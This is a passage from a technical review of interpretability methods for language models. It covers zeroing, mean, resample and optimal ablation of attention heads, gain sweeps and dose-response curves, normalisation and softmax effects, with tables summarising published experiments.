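| Drop on copying, random heads | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
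| Drop on copying, layer-matched heads | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |
| Specificity, chosen heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Specificity, random heads | 0.011 (−0.130 to 0.163) | 0.023 (−0.159 to 0.222) |
| p-value for specificity | 0.078 | 0.001 |

Subtracting one drop from the other compares them directly. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe a common mistake in which researchers find a significant effect in one condition but not in another, and conclude that the two effects differ. Effects of almost the same size can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, so only a direct comparison shows whether they differ.

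They also warn against treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect. The value of 0.274 does not establish that the five heads serve all tasks equally. Arithmetic is also an awkward comparison for GPT-2 small because the model cannot add. A lower log-probability for the correct sum is therefore not a loss of arithmetical skill, and might only reflect a weaker tendency to write a number after an equals sign. A task that the model performs well would be a more informative comparison, but Huang did not try other comparison tasks.

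### Comparisons for gains above 1

These comparisons also apply when the experimenter strengthens a head, but "the same treatment" can then mean either the same gain or an added vector of the same length. Raising a head's gain from 1 to g adds g − 1 times the head's term to the layer's update. If the chosen head's term has length 2 and a comparison head's term has length 0.5, a gain of 3 adds a vector of length 4 for the chosen head but only 1 for the comparison head. The comparison head would need a gain of 9 to add a vector of length 4.

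Giving the studied head and a comparison head the same gain of 3 tests whether tripling the output of any head in that layer would have the same effect. Setting the comparison head's gain so that both added vectors have the same length tests whether any change of that size would have the same effect. An experimenter can run both comparisons, but matching lengths can require a large gain, such as 9, which may push the comparison head far outside its normal range. In models that normalise the attention update, the experimenter should compare lengths after normalisation, because normalising changes them.

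The sizes also need to be measured on the prompts used in the experiment. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied components that help models judge whether statements are true or false. They found that setting a component to zero removes different amounts of its true-or-false signal on different prompts. Scaling a head's output by a fixed gain has the same limitation, because the gain sets the proportion of the change but not its size.

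Comparison heads may be even more important for strong interventions than for removal. When Kadir and Sonntag forced chosen heads to attend to one part of an image, none of their 12 selections influenced the answer more than layer-matched random sets did. When they stopped the heads from attending to the image, several of the same selections clearly had more influence than the random sets. A small pilot suggested that some selections might also have more influence under weaker forcing. Forcing attention changes attention scores, so it is not a gain, but a very large gain could hide differences between heads in a similar way.

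A large gain can also look helpful because it damages the model. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a logit 3 higher than the correct one. If the gain disrupts the model enough to pull all its logits closer together, the logit difference rises from −3 towards 0, which looks like an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the log-probability of each answer separately.

The experimenter should also measure general text quality. A common measure is perplexity, which is *e* raised to the model's average loss per token, in nats, on ordinary text. Lower is better, and an average loss of 3 nats gives a perplexity of about 20. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) plots improvement on a target task against perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Some of the methods it compares raise perplexity sharply when they steer the model strongly.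 *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* checks for a more specific side effect of amplifying heads by measuring the model's accuracy on culturally neutral questions.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) describes a fuller design for such checks. Raj added a fixed vector to the residual stream instead of scaling heads, but the same comparisons can also be used for heads. The study compared each vector with random vectors of the same length, vectors built from shuffled labels, and vectors that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The original vectors changed the target behaviours much more than any of these. An equivalent test for heads would set the comparison heads' gains so that scaling them disturbs predictions on unrelated text as much as scaling the chosen heads does.

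Raj also limited how much accuracy the model could lose on three general tests, chose the strongest setting within that limit, and tested that setting on new data without further adjustment. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5 per cent of the chosen settings kept their effect on behaviour and stayed within the accuracy limit. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7 per cent did. Some settings that passed the general tests still damaged abilities that those tests did not cover.

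## Setting the gain to zero

In 2019, Michel and colleagues set the gain of one head at a time to 0 in a model that translates English into French. The model's encoder, the half that reads the English sentence, has six layers of 16 heads. The researchers measured the quality of the French with BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. The full model scored 36.05.

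Removing a head changed the score significantly for only 8 of the 96 encoder heads, and half of those removals improved it. The largest fall for any head was 0.53 points and the largest rise was 0.24. With a threshold of p < 0.01, about one of the 96 tests would be significant by chance, so most of these eight small effects are probably real.

Michel and colleagues also tested BERT, after training it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For most of its 144 heads, removing that head alone made little difference. They then removed all but the best head in a single layer. This didn't significantly reduce BERT's accuracy, whichever layer they chose. In the translation model, the other heads did matter in one layer, the last of those connecting the French output to the English input. Removing them lowered the model's score by 13.56 BLEU points.

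Later work on larger models has found heads that matter far more. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) zeroed single heads in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads. Removing one head in the second layer lowered accuracy by 81.3 points on mathematics and 63.4 points on programming. The damaged model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning, and on one programming test it answered every question with a function that checks for prime numbers. Bair and colleagues call the few heads with such broad effects "universal heads".

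### A gradient estimate of removal

Zeroing heads one at a time takes a separate run over the data for each head. Michel and colleagues also wanted a cheaper score for deciding which heads to prune, and they obtained one by treating the gain as a continuous variable. Let L(g) be the model's loss on a text when one head has gain g, and let L′(1) be the slope of the loss at a gain of 1. A straight line with that slope predicts the loss at a gain of 0:

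L(0) ≈ L(1) + (0 − 1) × L′(1) = L(1) − L′(1)

The estimated effect of removal is therefore −L′(1). By the chain rule, L′(1) equals the dot product of the head output and the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, supplies this gradient for every head in a single backward pass. The score of a head is the average size of the slope over many texts:

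score = average of |L′(1)|

The absolute value prevents a head's helpful effects on some texts from cancelling its harmful effects on others. A harmful head can therefore score as high as a helpful one, so the score measures how sensitive the model is to a head but not whether the head helps or harms.

Michel and colleagues rescaled the scores within each layer and removed heads in steps of 10 per cent, starting with the lowest-scoring. They could prune up to 20 per cent of the heads in the translation model and 40 per cent in BERT before performance fell noticeably. Beyond those levels it fell sharply. Almost every encoder head had looked dispensable when removed alone, perhaps because the remaining components can make up for the loss of one head, though not of many.

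The gradient estimate is accurate only if the loss is close to linear between gains of 1 and 0. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and the correct token's logit exceeds the other's by 2 + 4g, where g is a head's gain. At a gain of 1, the logit difference is 6, the loss is 0.002 nats and the slope is −0.010, so the estimated rise in loss from removing the head is 0.010. At a gain of 0, the logit difference is 2 and the loss is 0.127, so the real rise is 0.124, more than 12 times the estimate. The estimate is too small because the correct token already has nearly all the probability at a gain of 1, so small changes in the gain barely affect the loss there.

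Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, object to gradient scores in general because a gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the unmodified model. One remedy, called integrated gradients, is to average the slope over several gains between 0 and 1. In the example, the slopes at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 give an estimate of 0.122, close to the true 0.124. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) uses this method with the head's average output, rather than zero, as the replacement value, and notes that the estimate equals the measured effect apart from the error of using a finite number of steps. The single-gradient score is still used for comparison. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests its method of finding important heads against both the single gradient and a five-step average.

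### Why zero is not a neutral value

Zeroing a head is not a clean test, because training does not require a head to output zero when the input contains nothing relevant to it. Huang lists this as a limitation of the GPT-2 experiments because the later layers never received an exact zero from the head during training, so part of the drop could come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of a computation. Huang did not repeat the test with another replacement value.

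Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, make the problem precise by splitting a head output into two parts:

z(x) = μ + δ(x)

The head's output on text x is z(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is its average output over a reference set of texts and δ(x) is the deviation from that average. Zeroing removes both terms. Mean ablation replaces the output with μ, so it removes only δ(x).

A hypothetical head adds 5.5 to one entry of the residual stream when a name in the text repeats and 4.5 when none does, so it adds 5 on average. For simplicity, nothing else writes to this entry and there is no normalisation. A neuron in a later feed-forward block reads the entry and, when the entry is below 3, raises the logit of a wrong answer by the shortfall. In the unmodified model, the entry never gets that low.

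| | Entry when a name repeats | Entry when no name repeats | Logit added to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Both interventions delete the information about repeated names, but only zeroing also activates the neuron, which lowers the logit difference by 3. An experimenter who saw this drop might conclude that the model was using that information, even though the neuron would have behaved the same way without it. In a real model, the next normalisation layer would add to the disturbance.

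Real models probably contain heads whose output has a large constant part. Many language models place a special marker at the start of every text. The marker has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its value vector in a given head is the same for every text, and a head that attends almost entirely to the marker has an almost constant output. Bair and colleagues found that one universal head in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B attends overwhelmingly to this marker. Zeroing the head lowered the model's programming score by 47 points. The model may need the constant that the head supplies. Mean ablation would test this, but they did not report it for the universal heads.

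For most entries of a head's output, zero may be nearly the same replacement as the mean. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) plots how often each entry takes each value in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and most entries are spread symmetrically around zero. A minority centre on other values, and some have two peaks, neither at zero. The mean can also be a poor replacement for an entry with two peaks, because it may fall between them, at a value the head rarely produces.

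### Mean-centred scaling

The same split gives a second way to apply a gain. Ordinary scaling multiplies the whole head output, while mean-centred scaling multiplies only the deviation:

ordinary: g × z(x) = gμ + gδ(x)

mean-centred: μ + g × (z(x) − μ) = μ + gδ(x)

The table applies both to the head that adds 5.5 or 4.5.

| Gain | Ordinary scaling | Mean-centred scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 |
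| 0.5 | 2.75 and 2.25 | 5.25 and 4.75 |
| 1 | 5.5 and 4.5 | 5.5 and 4.5 |
| 2 | 11 and 9 | 6 and 4 |

A gain of 1 leaves the model unchanged in both versions. A gain of 0 is zero ablation in the ordinary version and mean ablation in the mean-centred one. At any given gain, both versions produce the same gap between texts with and without a repeated name. The ordinary version's output differs from the mean-centred version's only by an added constant, (g − 1)μ, which is −5 at a gain of 0 and 5 at a gain of 2. If a behaviour changes under ordinary scaling but not under mean-centred scaling, the constant caused the change.

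Mean-centred scaling requires the experimenter to choose a reference set, and this choice affects the result. Suppose a head adds 5 on arithmetic problems and 1 on all other texts. Its average over arithmetic problems is 5, so mean ablation with that reference set preserves the signal that marks a text as arithmetic. Its average over an equal mixture of the two is 3, so mean ablation with the mixture weakens that signal on arithmetic problems. The head can therefore look irrelevant to arithmetic in the first experiment and important in the second.

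The average can also differ between token positions. Park, Jeong and Kang recommend a reference set that matches the test prompts in position and template. This is easy for sentences like the one about John, Mary and the milk, where the names always appear in the same places. In ordinary text, the twelfth token may be a name in one passage and a comma in another, so an average over both doesn't describe either one. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the reference set, the replacement value and the measure as choices that affect the outcome of such interventions but that researchers often leave unstated.

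### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Researchers also use two other replacements for a head's output. Resample ablation uses the head's output on another, randomly chosen text. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, uses a single constant vector, optimised to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones. The optimisation starts from the mean and does not change the model's weights.

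| Replacement | What the experiment preserves of the head | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | What happens if the head is entirely absent? |
| Mean | Its average output | Does the model need this output to vary? |
| Resample | Its usual range of outputs, but not their match to the text | Does the model need an output that fits the present text? |
| Optimal | The constant that does least damage | How well can the model do without information about the text from this head? |

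None of the four replacements depends on the text the model is processing, so all four delete all the head's information about that text. They differ in how much other harm they do. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, the loss of the head's information, from spoofing, in which the replacement itself misleads the later layers. Setting off the neuron in the earlier example is spoofing. Resampling can mislead in a different way. If the other text was about Anna and Tom, the output taken from it may push the model towards "Anna", a name that is not in the sentence it is completing.

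Optimal ablation does no more damage than the other three methods on the texts used to fit it, if the optimiser finds the best constant. Zero and the mean are constants, so the best constant is at least as good as either. Resampling draws a different replacement each time. Its expected loss is the average of the losses that those replacements would cause if each stayed fixed for all texts, and this average cannot be lower than the loss from the best constant. Any additional damage under the other methods must therefore come from spoofing, since the optimal constant carries no more information about the text than their replacements do.

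Li and Janson measured this additional damage in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about the milk. They compared each method with a fifth, counterfactual ablation, which replaces the head's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. This preserves nearly everything about the sentence except the information under study, but it requires a suitable matching text for every example. Their results cover feed-forward blocks as well as heads.

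| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage under optimal ablation as a share of damage under this method, median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.907 |

For the median component, zeroing the output did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the optimal constant. Zeroing also gave the ranking least like that of counterfactual ablation. This result, in the second row, matters more for choosing heads, because a method that exaggerated every effect equally would still rank them correctly.

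Like mean ablation, optimal ablation can hide part of what a head does, because it replaces the head's output with a constant. Every sentence in this task ends where a name should follow, so a constant that raises the logits of all names can reproduce part of a head's effect. A head that makes the model produce a name, without affecting which one, would then appear unimportant. This is correct when measuring information that varies between the sentences, but not when measuring what the model would lose without the head.

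### Experiments that compared the replacements

In some experiments, the choice between zero and the mean made little difference. Bair and colleagues zeroed random sets of heads in Llama 3.1 8B and estimated each head's share of the damage to identify five heads that matter for mathematics. They then removed those five heads with each method. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics word problems, and the last column averages four tests of general language ability and knowledge. The figures are changes in percentage points, with standard deviations over repetitions of the search.

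| Replacement | GSM8K | Plain arithmetic | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −40.6 ± 6.8 | −60.2 ± 4.3 | −1.0 ± 0.8 |
| Mean | −36.3 ± 5.9 | −55.4 ± 9.4 | −1.0 ± 0.5 |

The gap of 4.3 points on GSM8K is smaller than the variation between repetitions. Zeroing five random heads lowered the score by only about 6 points, so both zeroing and mean ablation show that the chosen heads matter more than random ones. The apparent roles of two of the heads may explain the similar results. Bair and colleagues note that Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had found one of them attending to the first number in a sum and another attending to the second. These numbers change from problem to problem, so the useful part of the heads' outputs should be mostly deviation from the mean, which both methods remove. Mean ablation confirms the effect of these five heads, but the search that selected them used zeroing,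 so the comparison doesn't show whether a search with mean ablation would have selected them.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also reached the same conclusions whether they used zeroing or mean ablation. They studied sets of heads and feed-forward blocks that seemed important for six tasks in five models. Zeroing the set for one task harmed that task about as much as zeroing another task's set did.

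Pochinkov and colleagues tested the replacements on a random half of the entries in the head outputs of several models, rather than on selected heads. They measured how accurately the models predicted words or, for the vision model ViT, classified images.

| Model | Unmodified | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 60.1% | 48.0% | 49.7% | 17.9% to 27.0% |
| RoBERTa | 73.0% | 48.7% | 51.1% | 16.1% to 24.8% |
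| ViT | 80.3% | 48.7% | 48.7% | 39.3% |

Setting outputs to zero and setting them to their mean did similar amounts of harm, as the symmetric spread of most entries around zero would suggest. Resampling did much more harm, but Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacement outputs from runs on random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels. Outputs from other prompts for the same task would probably disrupt the later layers less.

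The choice mattered more in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), where García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo tried to find the smallest part of GPT-2 small that could complete acronyms, such as CEO after "The Chief Executive Officer (". Their procedure starts at the last layer and removes one head at a time. After each removal, it measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones and restores the head if the additional change exceeds a threshold.

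At the same threshold, zeroing generally left a larger model than mean ablation did. Zeroing could shrink the model by at most about 20 per cent before accuracy collapsed, and its results were less consistent across repeated runs. Mean ablation shrank the model by 33 per cent, and the smaller model still completed every test acronym correctly. It kept all the feed-forward blocks but only two of the 144 heads. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that zeroing a head disturbs the components after it, so the procedure has to keep more heads. With mean ablation, the average outputs of the other 142 heads remain in the model as constants, so the result shows only that two heads are enough when those constants are present.

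Park, Jeong and Kang had the opposite problem, because mean ablation barely separated the groups of heads they wanted to compare. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to reason at length, on problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition. The heads in one group seemed to become active through the reasoning training, while those in the other seemed to be active only before it. Zeroing the first group lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.0 per cent, and zeroing the second lowered it to 53.0. In a pilot with five heads per group, mean ablation of either group lowered the score from about 60 to about 50.

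They attribute the similar drops to the reference set, whose prompts vary so widely in length, content and stage of reasoning that no average represents them well. Alternatively, the deviations of the two groups may matter equally, and the gap under zeroing may come from their constant parts. The pilot does not distinguish between these explanations. Separating the groups is also a weak reason to prefer a method, since the groups may not differ in the way the experimenter expects.

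### Zeroing as a test of complete removal

The better argument for zeroing is that it directly tests what happens to a model's performance when a group of heads is completely turned off, which is what Park, Jeong and Kang wanted to know. They accept that the test is aggressive. They interpret a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model depends on the heads in this sense, not as an accurate measure of what the heads compute.

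The case for zeroing a head is clearest when the purpose is pruning. García-Carrasco and colleagues point out that zeroing a head has the same effect as deleting it from the model. In GPT-2 small, deleting a head removes about 197,000 weights. Mean ablation allows the same weights to be removed, but a constant vector of 768 numbers has to replace the head. Zeroing also needs no reference set, so two laboratories that zero the same head on the same prompts run the same experiment.

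Using comparison heads does not fully address the objection that zero is an unusual value. Zeroing a chosen head with an average output of 5 will disturb later layers more than zeroing comparison heads with averages near zero. The experimenter can avoid this by also matching the heads on the size of their average output.

Running both tests on the same head is more informative than running one. If zeroing and mean ablation both cause a large drop, the model depends on the part of the output that varies with the text. If only zeroing does, the model probably depends on the constant part, or is at least disrupted by its absence. The second possibility is worth checking for Huang's five heads because most are in the first two layers, where Bair and colleagues found the universal heads in other models. Mean ablation would show how much of the damage to copying and arithmetic comes from losing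 a constant.

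## Sweeping the gain from zero to above one

Removing a head compares only two gains, 0 and 1. A dose-response curve (the term comes from pharmacology) plots the measured behaviour at a series of gains, usually including some above 1. It can distinguish heads that look identical in a removal test. The table gives invented logit differences for four heads.

| Gain | Head A | Head B | Head C | Head D |
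|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

Removing any one of heads A, B and C (a gain of zero) lowers the logit difference by 2. Strengthening A (a gain above one) raises the logit difference, strengthening B leaves it unchanged, and strengthening C lowers it.

*Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) uses a series of multipliers to distinguish scaling from deletion. It scales directions in weight matrices rather than the outputs of heads, but the same reasoning applies. A multiplier between 0 and 1 keeps the directions the model learned and only reduces their strength, so the experiment tests whether the behaviour depends on that strength.

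### What the shape can mean

A steadily rising curve, like head A's, suggests that the behaviour depends on the strength of the head's output, not just its presence. If a head does the right thing too weakly, a larger gain should help. Larger gains did not help an immature head in *Copying Before Suppression*, where accuracy stayed below chance up to a gain of 16.

A saturating curve, like head B's, may mean that a later component's response levels off once the head's signal passes a threshold. It may also mean that the measure has reached its ceiling, as log-probability does near 0. Plotting the logit difference too helps distinguish these explanations. If the logit difference keeps rising while the log-probability levels off, the ceiling is more likely.

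A flat curve may mean that the head does not matter or that the measure misses the change. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, found the second case in Stable Diffusion 3, a text-to-image model. They reduced heads' attention to the most-attended tokens in steps, from the normal amount to none. A score for how well the image matches the text stayed flat, and every 95 per cent confidence interval included zero, but the images changed. In a separate test on 64 prompts, hiding the single most-attended token changed the images by 0.347 on a scale of perceptual distance, where 0 means identical, compared with 0.053 for hiding a random token.

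An interval that includes zero is weak evidence for a flat curve, because a small or noisy experiment can produce one even when the curve isn't flat. Wu and Summa therefore chose to treat any change in the matching score smaller than 0.002 as negligible. When they removed the most-attended token in one layer, the whole interval, from −0.0017 to 0.0007, fell within that margin.

Curves that reverse, like head C's, are the hardest to interpret. A curve may reverse because a large gain pushes later components outside their normal range and damages the model, but it can also reverse when no other component responds at all.

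### How normalisation bends the curve

Consider a head in the last layer whose output reaches the logits only through the final normalisation. Let *o* be the head's term in the update, *r* everything else in the residual stream, and *w* the direction that the model reads to produce the logit difference. If normalisation divides the residual stream by its length, the score at gain g is:

score(g) = w · (r + g·o) / |r + g·o|

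The numerator changes linearly with g, but the denominator also depends on g. The table gives an example with w = (1, 0), r = (1, 3) and o = (1, −1).

| Gain | r + g·o | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 3) | 3.16 | 0.316 |
| 1 | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0.707 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3.16 | 0.949 |
| 3 | (4, 0) | 4.00 | 1.000 |
| 5 | (6, −2) | 6.32 | 0.949 |
| 10 | (11, −7) | 13.04 | 0.844 |

The score rises until the gain reaches 3 and then falls. Normalisation keeps only the direction of the residual stream, and at a gain of 3 that direction is exactly *w*. Larger gains turn the vector past *w* and towards the head's own direction. As the gain grows without limit, the score approaches 0.707, which is also the unmodified model's score in this example. An experimenter who tested only a gain of 1,000 would conclude that the head has almost no effect.

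Setting the derivative of the score to zero gives the position of the turning point. With a = w·r, b = w·o and c = r·o:

g* = (b|r|² − ac) / (a|o|² − bc)

Here a and b are both 1, c is −2, |r|² is 10 and |o|² is 2, so g* = 12/4 = 3. The formula gives at most one turning point, so normalisation alone cannot explain a curve for a single prompt that turns twice.

At a gain of 1, the slope of the curve is 0.354. A straight line with this slope predicts that removing the head will lower the score by 0.354, close to the true fall of 0.391. At a gain of 5, the same line predicts a score of 2.12, but the true score is 0.949 and no score can exceed 1. The gradient score for pruning is also based on the slope at the unmodified model. This slope can therefore give a fair estimate of the effect of removing a head but be useless for predicting the effect of strong amplification.

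Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied the same effect in real models. They wrote the change in the correct token's logit after removing a last-layer head as:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

S is the normalisation divisor before the removal and S′ is the divisor after it. If removing the head shortens the residual stream, S′ is smaller than S, and the division enlarges everything that remains, which can outweigh the loss of the head's contribution. Suppose r is (4, 3), o is (1, 1) and *w* is still (1, 0). The head adds 1 to the score's numerator, but removing the head raises the score from 5/6.40 = 0.781 to 4/5 = 0.800.

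Rushing and Nanda observed this reversal in Pythia-160M, a small language model whose attention and feed-forward blocks in each layer read the same input. A last-layer head therefore affects the logits only through the final normalisation. Zeroing one such head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct contribution to it was positive. They estimate that normalisation may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair, the rest of the model's tendency to compensate for a removed head's direct contribution. In GPT-2, the last feed-forward block also reads the output of last-layer heads, so the score formula applies only if the experimenter holds that block's output fixed.

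Repeating the sweep with the final divisor fixed at its unmodified value makes the curve for such a head a straight line. Any difference between this line and the original curve comes from normalisation.

### Competition between tokens

The softmax function can also reverse a curve if the experimenter measures probability. In this example, the next word after "John gave the milk to" can be "Mary", "her" or "the". Each unit of gain adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" and 3 to the logit of "her", with no normalisation.

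| Gain | Mary | her | the | Logit difference, "Mary" minus "the" | Probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 2 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 0.12 |

The head raises the logit of "Mary" at every gain, and the logit difference rises linearly with the gain. But the head raises the logit of "her" slightly more, so at high gains probability shifts from "Mary" to "her". At a gain of 5, the probability of "Mary" is the same as with the head removed.

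Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that this pattern is typical in a simplified model of steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream to push the model towards a concept. As the strength of the vector increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a single peak and then falls. The exceptions are the tokens the vector promotes most, whose probability keeps rising, and those it promotes least, whose probability keeps falling. Tokens in the target concept peak at higher strengths than other tokens. Experiments on eleven language models supported the theory.

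Scaling a head differs from steering because the head's output changes with the prompt. But for a given prompt, raising the gain from 1 to g adds g − 1 times a fixed vector at each position, so the same competition between tokens can occur. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the steering strength at which the peak occurs depends on the prompt. A gain that works well for one prompt can be too strong for another.

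### Scaling chosen links in a head

*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, by Avrile Floro and Luca Benedetto, contains the most detailed recent sweep of attention heads. It studies whether a model connects a cultural item with the group it comes from. In one question, a festival needs a speaker on Feng Shui and has two equally experienced candidates, a Chinese person and a white American. The model can choose either person or answer that both are equally suitable. The benchmark counts the Chinese candidate as correct here, but counts the neutral answer as correct when the topic is something like cryptocurrency trading. Floro and Benedetto leave open whether that is the right policy.

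They built 847 pairs of prompts covering 66 cultural items. One prompt in each pair includes the related group, and the other replaces it with an unrelated one. They calculated the log-odds of the neutral answer for each prompt, then subtracted the unrelated prompt's value from the related prompt's. The binding strength is the size of the average difference. A large value means the model is much more likely to choose a person when one of the candidates belongs to the related group.

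Floro and Benedetto identified two or three heads per model and scaled only the part of each head's output that depends on the links from the related group's name to the cultural item:

scaled output = o_cut + g × (o_full − o_cut)

Here o_full is the normal head output and o_cut is the output after cutting those links. A gain of 0 removes only the links, so the result is not comparable with the result of zeroing the whole head.

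The formula also changes the rest of the head's output. When the experimenter cuts a link, softmax redistributes its attention among the remaining tokens. Suppose the links hold 20 per cent of the head's attention at some position and the other tokens hold 80. At a gain of 3, the formula gives the same output as a head with 60 per cent of its attention on the links and 40 per cent elsewhere. At a gain of 5, all the attention is on the links. If the links had started with more than 20 per cent, a gain of 5 would give the other tokens negative weights, which softmax never produces. An effect at a high gain may therefore come partly from weakening or reversing the other tokens' contribution to the head's output.

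*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) separates these effects in an experiment on irrelevant text placed before a question. It compares four changes to a head's output: deleting the irrelevant text's share, amplifying the remainder, doing both, and amplifying the whole output by the same factor. In a Mistral model, amplifying the whole output raised the log-probability of the correct answer more than deleting and amplifying together, but it also raised the logit of a wrong answer when the irrelevant text was short. Floro and Benedetto did not compare their formula with an ordinary gain on the same heads, so their curves do not show how much of the effect depends on selecting the links.

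They tested gains of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 on four models, each in a base version and an instruct version, which was trained further to follow instructions. The table shows the percentage change in binding strength relative to a gain of 1.

| Model | Gain 0 | Gain 0.5 | Gain 2 | Gain 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B instruct | −23 | −9 | +8 | +9 |
| Mistral 7B base | −9 | −2 | +13 | +10 |
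| Gemma 2 9B instruct | −13 | −5 | +5 | +7 |
| Gemma 2 9B base | −14 | −6 | +6 | +9 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B instruct | −12 | −6 | +8 | +11 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B base | −17 | −11 | +4 | +3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruct | −16 | −5 | +2 | −2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | −14 | −5 | +9 | +2 |

Floro and Benedetto classify four curves as rising throughout (both Gemma versions and the instruct versions of Mistral and Nemo), two as mildly saturating (the base versions of Mistral and Nemo) and the two Llama curves as reversing. Most of the rising curves also bend a good deal. In Mistral instruct, raising the gain from 0 to 1 adds 23 points, but raising it from 1 to 3 adds only 9, compared with the 46 it would add if the curve continued at its initial rate.

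The percentages are relative to very different binding strengths, 3.45 in Mistral instruct but only 0.044 in Mistral base. The drop from 13 to 10 per cent in the base model is therefore a change of about 0.001, which is too small to tell whether the curve really turns down.

The reversal in Llama instruct is also small, but it takes binding strength below its normal level. Floro and Benedetto suggest that Llama's two heads do more to retrieve cultural knowledge than to decide when to use it. Cutting the links lowered a measure of cultural knowledge by 31 per cent and binding strength by only 16 per cent. If they are right, amplifying the heads might supply more knowledge without improving the decision. This fits the data, but so would an effect of normalisation or a disturbance in later layers. The heads are in layers 7 and 8 of 32, so many later components could respond to the change. Repeating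 the sweep with the normalisation divisors in later layers held fixed would test the normalisation explanation.

The evidence that these particular heads matter comes from removal. For each instruct model, Floro and Benedetto drew 100 random sets of heads from the same layers, each with as many heads as the chosen set, and cut the same links. The average change in binding strength was within 0.2 per cent of zero in every model. Cutting the chosen heads' links lowered it by 12 to 23 per cent, more than any of the 400 random sets did. Cutting the links from the unrelated group's name raised it by 5 to 6 per cent in the instruct models. Floro and Benedetto did not amplify the random heads, so the curves have no random-head comparison above a gain of 1.

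### Effects on generated answers

Floro and Benedetto also had the instruct models generate answers at gains of 0, 2, 3 and 5. Each cell of the table gives two changes in accuracy, in percentage points. The first is for cultural questions, where the benchmark's correct answer is to choose the related group, and the second is for neutral questions, where the correct answer is to treat the groups equally.

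| Model | Gain 0 | Gain 2 | Gain 3 | Gain 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −4.5 / +0.1 | +2.6 / −0.4 | +2.4 / −0.8 | +3.1 / −2.2 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | −2.2 / +0.1 | +1.6 / −0.6 | +2.2 / −0.6 | +4.2 / −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.5 / +1.2 | +1.3 / −1.0 | +1.3 / −1.7 | +2.2 / −5.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −2.3 / +0.3 | +2.1 / −0.3 | +2.2 / −0.8 | +3.0 / −1.9 |

At gains of 2 and 3, Mistral, Nemo and Gemma improve by about 2 points on cultural questions and lose less than 1 point on neutral ones. At a gain of 5, they also start to favour one person on neutral questions. Llama loses more points than it adds at gains of 3 and 5. The base models show no reliable trade-off.

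At a gain of 3, Llama's accuracy on cultural questions is still above normal, even though its binding strength has fallen below normal. The two measures can move in opposite directions because binding strength is the difference between related and unrelated prompts. If amplification makes the model more likely to choose a person on both kinds of prompt, the difference can shrink while the model gets more cultural questions right. The losses on neutral questions are consistent with this. Someone who looked only at cultural questions would have concluded that a gain of 5 was best for every model.

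### Negative gains

Some earlier experiments continued the sweep below zero. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. The model could repeat "London" from the prompt or give "Warsaw", which it had memorised in training. They paired 248 countries with false capitals to make 62,992 prompts.

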